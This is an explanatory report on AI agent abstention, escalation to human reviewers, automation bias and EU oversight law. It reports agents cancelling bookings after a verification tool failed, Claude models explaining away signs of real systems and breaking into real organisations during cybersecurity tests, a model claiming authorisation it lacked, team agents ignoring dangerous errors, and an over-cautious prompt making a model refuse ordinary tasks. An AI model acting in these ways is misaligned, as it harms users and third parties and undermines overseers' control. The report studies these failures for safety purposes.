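On the tasks where agents should have held back, they did so properly in 59.9% of runs. In 19.7% they went ahead. In 17.8% they withheld the action without saying so, which does no immediate damage but leaves the user waiting for something that won't happen.

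In the remaining 2.6% of runs (115), the agent took the action and then said that it should not proceed, which is called abstention after the fact. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. The contradiction was in the user's request, so they could have found it before using any tool. The error rate varied by model. On tasks that involved a change, GPT-5.1 made the error in 10.1% of the runs where it should have held back, and GPT-5.2 in 8.6%.

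This is rarer than going ahead, but it can be worse for the user, who may believe that nothing has happened. In the flight case, it would be dangerous to say only "I couldn't complete your request." The reply should start with what has changed, according to the tool log: "I have cancelled your flight and have not booked another."

Putting the checks first would prevent only some failures. Liu and colleagues separately studied reasons to defer that appear partway through a task (a failed tool, conflicting evidence and a newly discovered danger). In 74% of the failures, the problem had already appeared in a tool's output and the agent carried on. In 23%, the agent never came across the problem, and in 3% it acted before the problem could have appeared.

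Liu and colleagues compared seven models on a task in which agents were not allowed to cancel a booking unless they had verified the traveller, but the verification tool was broken. Only GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 stopped. GPT-5.5 tried the tool five times, got an error each time and cancelled anyway. Opus 4.7 never tried the tool and checked the user's account instead.

Ordinary software can make such a check binding. The cancellation tool could reject any request that lacks a receipt from a successful verification, so enforcement would not depend on the agent's judgement. Liu and colleagues describe a similar proposal by Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, in which a checkpoint blocks a tool call if its instructions, verification or authority are incomplete. The system then asks a clarifying question, runs a limited further check or hands the case to a person. In a live system, the receipt should also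 expire quickly, because somebody else may change the booking after the check.

### Restraint, skill and needless stops

Models that are better at completing tasks aren't necessarily better at holding back. Models passed an average of 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should abstain. The tasks were paired, one of each kind, and passing one was almost unrelated to passing the other (average correlation −0.10). GPT-5.5 passed more of the tasks that called for action than GPT-5.4 did (87.3% versus 76.6%), but fewer of those that called for abstaining (61.2% versus 68.0%).

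Part of this is a matter of willingness. A model that becomes more eager to act will pass more of the first tasks and fewer of the second, even if it tells them apart as well as before. Liu and colleagues therefore also calculated

d′ = z(abstention rate when it should abstain) − z(abstention rate when it should act)

where *z* converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve. A model that can't tell the two kinds of task apart scores 0. The results ranged from 0.99 for GPT-4o to 2.06 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and GPT-5.5 scored 1.78 compared with 1.37 for GPT-5.4. So GPT-5.5 was better than its predecessor at recognising when to stop, but it was also more inclined to act.

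Instructions can change that inclination. Liu and colleagues gave three models a strict paragraph telling them to check each request for ambiguity, contradictions and missing tools, and to refuse or ask if they found any of these.

| Model | Strict paragraph | Passed when it should act | Passed when it should abstain | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | No | 91.7% | 44.0% | 40.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | 84.7% | 75.1% | 62.9% |
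| DeepSeek V4 Pro | No | 86.9% | 43.0% | 36.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Yes | 87.6% | 67.0% | 58.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No | 76.1% | 79.0% | 59.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | 56.4% | 92.9% | 51.2% |

(Opus 4.7 starts at 59.1% here and not 59.4% because this analysis counts unusable runs slightly differently.)

Adding one paragraph raised Gemini 3 Flash's score above the best in the main test. This result probably overstates how well the method works, because the researchers wrote the paragraph with the eight reasons in mind. Opus 4.7 was already cautious, and the same paragraph made it worse overall. It abstained on 40.7% of the tasks it should have completed, up from 18.8%.

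Half of the tasks in this test call for restraint. Suppose that in ordinary use only 50 of 1,000 do. At the rates in the table, the paragraph would make Opus 4.7 handle about 7 more of those 50 correctly and fail about 187 more of the other 950. That is about 27 ordinary tasks lost for each mistake avoided. For Gemini 3 Flash the figure is about four. The same instruction could therefore be sensible for one model and very wasteful for another, so a company should measure both kinds of error before adding it. (The costs in "How the level of risk sets the response" determine how many lost tasks are acceptable.)

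### When the premise is false

An agent can also fail to stop because it relies on false information. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

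The premise came from the models' own instructions, so it was reasonable at first. But evidence against it accumulated, and Claude Mythos 5 mostly explained it away. Anthropic later showed each tool output from that run separately to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly said so about only 1%. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the fresh copies lacked the context in which the model had been told that everything was simulated. A second model, used only for research, spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and still reached the wrong conclusion.

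Doubt alone didn't stop Mythos 5 either. Anthropic replayed the run from a point just before a harmful step and added stronger evidence that the systems were real. The model then said the systems might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still went outside the test environment in roughly 45%, about as often as before. It abandoned its original plan in every replay only when the output stated outright that the model had reached a live machine on the public internet.

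Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic asked whether it was authorised, it said yes 75% of the time. When asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's system, it conceded every time that it was not authorised. An agent that has to name the source of its permission before it acts might therefore catch an error that it would miss if asked only whether it had permission.

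The timing of a reminder also matters. A message restating which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next step, but in only 40% when the model had taken three turns since. A rule given at the start of a long task may have much less effect by the time the agent reaches the irreversible step, so the software should repeat it just before that step.

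Agents need a way to give up as well. When Anthropic changed the research model's instructions to let it end a broken task without penalty, the model ended the task every time, within four turns of finding that its target had gone offline. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort after its target became unreachable, but the command didn't work because of another misconfiguration. The model tried to abort seven more times and eventually entered somebody else's system.

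Newer models did better in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to know what they would do in a real one.

The tests ran without the safeguards that Anthropic builds into its products, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. It has commissioned an independent investigation from the evaluator METR. In July it reported that the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation, but it now says it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' own statements.

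### Safe ways to wait

An agent that holds back can often do something useful in the meantime.

**Preparing a draft** leaves only the final step. The assistant can enter the Tarnbrook payment in the banking software without releasing it. It should leave the unconfirmed account number blank, because a busy manager may approve a completed form without reading it. The assistant also has to make sure the software won't send the draft automatically with the next batch.

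**Taking a reversible step** gets some of the benefit of acting without the permanent risk. An agent can move files to a folder for 30 days before anyone deletes them, or reserve a seat without paying for it. Somebody should first test that the step can be reversed. An email "recall" button, for example, may not retrieve a message the recipient has already opened.

**Setting an expiry time on a hold** prevents a delay from becoming a refusal that nobody chose. The assistant might hold the payment until noon on the day before it is due, then send the case to a person if the supplier still hasn't confirmed the account. It should not pay just because the time has run out, unless somebody with authority has decided in advance that paying late would be worse than paying wrongly.

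**Completing the undisputed part** works only if the parts are independent. Once the company has confirmed the account and the delivery, it could pay Tarnbrook £2,400 and hold back the £240 that depends on the price list. Until then, it should hold back the full amount, because the doubt about the account applies to the whole payment. Cancelling a flight and booking its replacement are not independent, even though they use different tools.

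Whichever of these the agent chooses, it should say what it has done, what it is holding back, what would release it and when the hold ends. ("Sending a case to a person" covers what a reviewer needs.) A hold message for the invoice could read:

> I have not paid this invoice. I have drafted a payment of £2,640 and will leave the account number blank until Tarnbrook confirms it. If we have no confirmation by noon on 10 December, the day before payment is due, I will send the case to the finance manager.

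### What OpenAI and Anthropic say about pausing

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's rules, the *Model Spec*, treats acting on a misunderstanding and making a mistake in execution as separate risks. To reduce the first, the model should work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask "clarifying questions as appropriate." To reduce the second, it should control side effects, among other things. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents are expected to fill in missing details themselves while "carefully controlling real-world side effects." The model must therefore judge which details are safe to guess, and the results for missing parameters and ambiguous instructions suggest that models often misjudge this.

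Anthropic's general rules are in the constitution by Askell and Carlsmith, which is the final authority on how Claude should behave. *Executing Actions with Care*, an unofficial copy of instructions for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, is more specific. According to this copy, the agent can freely take local, reversible steps such as editing files or running tests. By default, it should ask the user before doing anything that is hard to reverse or affects shared systems, though users can tell it to work more independently.

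The reason given for this default in the copied instructions is that "the cost of pausing to confirm is low." That is usually true when a programmer is at the screen. It is less true when an agent works overnight and a question may wait eight hours for an answer, and it would be false for the factory whose fire insurance lapses at midnight.

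## Sending a case to a person

If Tarnbrook has not confirmed its bank details by noon on 10 December, the assistant sends the invoice to the finance manager. She has about a day to decide, and she may never have seen the case before.

### What a handover should contain

The manager needs to know what she has to decide and by when, what the evidence is and how old it is, why the assistant stopped, what it has already tried, and what she can do now. With some invented details, the handover could look like this:

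| Part | Tarnbrook invoice |
|---|---|
| Decision needed | Whether to pay £2,640, keep holding it or reject the invoice |
| Deadline | 5 pm on 11 December. If nobody decides by then, the payment stays on hold and a £50 late fee applies |
| Evidence and its dates | Invoice showing dispatch on 24 November 2026; bank details last checked on 6 October 2025; 2025 price list |
| Gap that caused the escalation | Nobody has confirmed that the sender is the approved supplier or that the account is current |
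| Already tried | Calls to the number in the supplier's record on 4, 7 and 9 December, with no answer; searches on 4 December for a purchase order and a delivery note, which found neither |
| Options | Hold and accept the fee; ask the purchasing team for another contact at the supplier; pay the account on record and risk the full amount |

*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a standard format for recording this kind of exchange. In one of its examples, an agent with low confidence and conflicting evidence declares that it is abstaining and gives a category, such as insufficient evidence, a policy conflict or a limit on its authority. Software called the coordinator records the declaration and escalates the case to a suitable person or group.

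The category helps determine who should receive the case. Someone in purchasing may be able to supply missing evidence, but only a manager can approve a payment above the assistant's limit. Without an explicit declaration, a decision to abstain could also look the same as a crash or a timeout in the company's records.

Another CHAP example covers a change of shift. The outgoing worker passes on a summary of each task, its status, the next action, anything blocking it and the policies that apply. The coordinator reassigns the tasks only after the incoming worker accepts them. Requiring acceptance would also be useful for the invoice, because an email to the manager doesn't show that she has taken on the case.

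CHAP is a draft from June 2026, and Shahid and colleagues say it still needs testing in real organisations. They also acknowledge that it can't stop a person from approving something without reading it.

### Who is more likely to be right

Many systems send a person the cases where the model's confidence is lowest. A sample policy in CHAP, for example, requires a full review whenever confidence is below 70%. This approach doesn't account for whether the reviewer would do any better than the model.

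Research on "learning to defer", its name for escalation, compares the two. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, give the standard rule, which is to send a case to the person if

P(person is right on this case) ≥ P(model is right on this case)

Two invented invoices show the difference:

| Case | Model is right | Person is right | Escalating when the model is below 70% | Learning to defer |
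|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smudged invoice | 60% | 55% | Sends it to the person | Leaves it with the model |
| Supplier that has just changed owners | 90% | 98% | Leaves it with the model | Sends it to the person |

Escalating by the model's confidence gives an average accuracy of 72.5% on these two cases, and learning to defer gives 79%. The rule treats all errors as equally bad and the person's time as free, so a company would also need the costs from "How the level of risk sets the response". To estimate the person's chance of being right, the company needs past cases with the correct answer and the person's unaided decision.

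Passing some cases to a person can help even if the person isn't better than the AI overall. *L2D-Clinical* (2026) tested this idea with two AI models and no people. On texts about drug side effects, a small model passed 7% of cases to a large language model that was weaker overall. The large model was right on 89% of the cases it was passed, compared with its 83.4% across all cases, and the two models together did better than the small model alone.

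A study with real doctors shows how much an ideal choice between person and model could gain. In Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw the answer and citations of CORA, an assistant that searches medical literature, and could change their own. The second and fourth figures here are calculated from the published counts:

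| Who decides | Correct answers out of 736 |
|---|---|
| Physician alone | 70.8% |
| CORA alone | 87.5% |
| Physician after seeing CORA's answer | 82.6% |
| Whichever of the two was right, chosen perfectly | 94.0% |

CORA was wrong in 92 cases, and the physicians' own answers were right in only 48 of them. So even a system that detected all its errors and sent only those cases to a physician would have corrected only about half. The questions came from public tests, which the model may have seen in training, so CORA's lead could be smaller in a clinic.

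*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) also argues that any second check reduces errors only if the two checkers fail on different cases. It proposes that each hospital measure how often the checkers' failures overlap on its own cases before it adopts a tool.

Reports on when a model should hold back often leave out the accuracy of the person who takes over the case. In *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026), a system that recommends epilepsy drugs matched the reference answer in 70% of all cases. In the 14% of cases where it was most confident, it matched 97% of the time, so it must have matched about 66% of the rest. Sending the rest to a doctor helps only if the doctor does better than that, and the doctor available may not be an epilepsy specialist.

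### How many cases people can review

Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases a day and escalates 5% of them, and each review takes six minutes. That makes 500 cases, or 50 hours of review, every day. If each reviewer can spend six hours a day on this work, the number of reviewers has these effects:

| Reviewers | Cases they can finish per day | Backlog after five days | Largest share of cases they can review |
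|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 600 | None that lasts | 6.0% |
| 8 | 480 | 100 cases | 4.8% |
| 6 | 360 | 700 cases | 3.6% |

With six reviewers, a case that arrives at the end of the fifth day waits almost two working days. By then, the deadline given in the handover may have passed.

Matching staff to the average load isn't enough either, because cases arrive unevenly. In the simplest queueing model, with one reviewer,

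average wait = share of time the reviewer is busy / (cases finished per hour − cases arriving per hour)

If a reviewer can finish ten cases an hour, people wait an average of 24 minutes when eight cases arrive per hour, 54 minutes when nine arrive, and nearly two hours at 9.5. If ten arrive per hour, the queue keeps growing.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, account for the queue when setting the threshold for escalation. Their rule works like Chow's, except that the cost of escalating includes the delay to other cases as well as the reviewer's time. If an error costs £400 and a review costs £30, the system escalates a case when its answer has less than a 92.5% chance of being right. If a long queue adds £50 in delays, the threshold falls to 80%. A case where that chance is 85% would then go to a reviewer when the queue is short but not when it is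 long. When the queue is full, the system can't escalate anything.

When reviews fell behind, this approach had lower excess costs than one that ignored the queue, in a test on medical exam questions answered by a small Qwen model. But Saketos and colleagues assumed that the experts were always right, as did *Fail Fast, or Ask* (2025), a study of reasoning models with human backup. If tired reviewers make more mistakes, the benefit of escalating falls just as the queue gets longer.

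A lower threshold may be acceptable for harms that can be given a price. For harms with a fixed limit, such as revealing an employee's bank details, the case should wait for a person however long the queue is, or the company should take on fewer cases. Abbas and colleagues want companies to report their escalation load along with accuracy, because human review can reduce severe failures but make a system too slow to use.

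Saketos and colleagues also point out that a system learns whether it was right only from the cases that reviewers see. If a few early reviews make one kind of case look safe, the system may stop escalating such cases and never get the feedback that would correct the mistake. Their method therefore starts by assuming that the model is unreliable. Random checks of accepted cases (see "Low-confidence matches") would also help.

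*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests matching the type of human oversight to the stakes. A person would approve each decision that is above a certain value or about a vulnerable person, and would only monitor the rest for exceptions. Reviewing only overall results takes the least time, but reviewers then discover harm to individuals late.

### Whether reviewers correct the system

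A reviewer who sees the system's suggestion may just accept it, a tendency called automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

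When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A real product might be wrong less often, but that could make its errors harder to notice.

The physicians in Chanda's study relied on the AI, CORA, more selectively. They corrected 110 of their own wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones. In 61 of the 171 cases where CORA could have corrected them, they ignored its advice and kept their wrong answer or chose another wrong one, which is why they did worse with CORA than it did alone.

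When the physician was right and CORA was wrong, physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases where they thought no citation supported CORA, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought one did. These numbers are small, and physicians whom CORA had already persuaded may have judged its citations more favorably. Still, a handover should include the exact passage behind each claim so that the reviewer can check whether it supports the claim.

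Explaining an AI's recommendation does not reliably stop people from being misled by it. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

#### Showing or hiding the suggestion

Hiding the AI's suggestion until the reviewer has decided reduces over-reliance, according to a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues cited in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026). However, people preferred and trusted the designs that did not make them decide first. The method also doesn't prevent every error. In Chanda's study, all the physicians answered before seeing CORA's answer, and some still switched from a right answer to a wrong one. The study had no group that saw CORA's answer first, so it can't show how many such errors answering first prevented.

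Hiding the suggestion permanently would also have lost the 110 corrections. For difficult cases, a sensible compromise is to show the reviewer the evidence, record her decision, then reveal the suggestion and let her reconsider. This is why the invoice handover gives no recommendation. If the extra step adds one minute to each review, the total review time in the earlier example rises from 50 hours a day to about 58.

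*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies but not in four others. The four studies that didn't find it all used experts on tasks from their own work, while five of the nine that did used paid online workers with no stake in the result. Dratsch and Chanda did test professionals in their own fields, but without real patients, so professionals may still check more carefully when they are responsible for the outcome.

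#### Tired reviewers and frequent alerts

Reviewers can also get worse during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a 2020 study of 197 radiologists who read mammograms at workshops. Specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. That means about 283 false alarms per 1,000 healthy patients instead of 173. Tiredness is a likely cause, though the sessions may have differed in other ways.

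Mou and colleagues propose using a reviewer's recent record to decide whether to send her the next case. Their method beat ordinary learning to defer in tests with simulated experts. But somebody has to verify her past decisions first. Giving her a break or bringing in a second reviewer may also be better than leaving a difficult case with the model.

A high rate of alerts is a separate problem from the time of day, which the mammogram study measured. If only one escalated case in 50 contains an error, a reviewer who approves everything is right 98% of the time and has little reason to look closely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 people, who corrected wrong AI suggestions less often when doing so took more effort. Approving and rejecting a case should therefore take the same number of clicks. A company can also test its reviewers by adding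 a few cases with known errors.

### When everyone assumes that someone else will act

When a case is sent to a group, nobody may take responsibility for it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied this in teams of AI agents. In one task, agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model.

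With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's detection rate for sepsis cases was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and only 1 to 5 points with two less capable models. On a second task, recommending news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, so one test of a model doesn't predict how its teams will behave on another.

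The main explanation for the sepsis result was diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often and found fewer of its dangerous errors. When they found one, they more often ignored it, explained it away or treated it as another agent's problem. Averaged over the models, the single agent led by 24.1 points, but controlling for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it reduced that lead to 3.9 points. The same explanation fitted the news task less well.

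Group chats, mutual review and a rule that agents must report any safety concern to the manager did not reliably close the gap. The reporting rule may have fallen short because agents that never test the whole program find nothing to report. Naming one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, raised the share of cases caught by 26.4 percentage points over the ordinary team. Combining the lead with a written safety specification raised it by 31.8 points and was the most reliable measure.

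These results come only from Claude models, but psychologists have described similar behaviour in groups of people since the 1960s. Messaging a shared finance inbox about the invoice would be a weak handover. The assistant should send the case to a named manager with authority to decide, and to a named deputy if the manager hasn't accepted it within a set time.

### What European law requires

Two European Union laws deal with human review and explanation. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data. This is the position in December 2026:

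| Rule | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | People must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively, which includes understanding its limits, overriding its output and stopping it | 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| AI Act, Article 86 | People whom a decision based on most Annex III systems seriously affects can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 |
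| GDPR, Article 22 | People have a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects. Where a contract or consent allows such a decision, they can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision | 25 May 2018 |

None of these rules would normally cover the Tarnbrook invoice, because the supplier is a company and checking invoices is not a listed high-risk use. They could apply when a bank refuses a person's loan application.

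The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set later dates for Article 14, citing late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* gives the new timetable. As amended, *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* postpones the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, which include Article 14. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so the general date applies to it. But the postponed sections also contain the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so it is unclear how much people can rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

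The GDPR may change too. On 21 October 2026, EU governments agreed on a negotiating position for amending it, but they still had to negotiate with the other EU institutions, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The existing Article 22 therefore still applies.

These rules contain little about uncertainty. Article 14 requires that reviewers can "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on a system, but the experiments suggest that awareness alone may not be enough. The article sets no confidence level below which a person must decide, no minimum time for a review and no test of whether reviewers catch errors. Technical standards could add some of these requirements, but by October 2026 only one had appeared, on quality management.

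Article 86 does not expressly require an explanation to mention a missing source, a doubtful match or an old record. A bank could name the main reasons for refusing a loan without saying that one of them came from a record last checked three years ago.

Article 22 applies only to decisions that are "solely" automated, and the text doesn't say how much a person has to do before a decision no longer counts as one. Regulators expect more than a formality, but a reviewer who has six minutes and sees the system's suggestion first may add little more than a signature. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* cites Ben Green's 2022 argument that rules on human oversight of government algorithms often amount to rubber stamps. A public authority could test this by measuring how often its reviewers overturn decisions known to be wrong.
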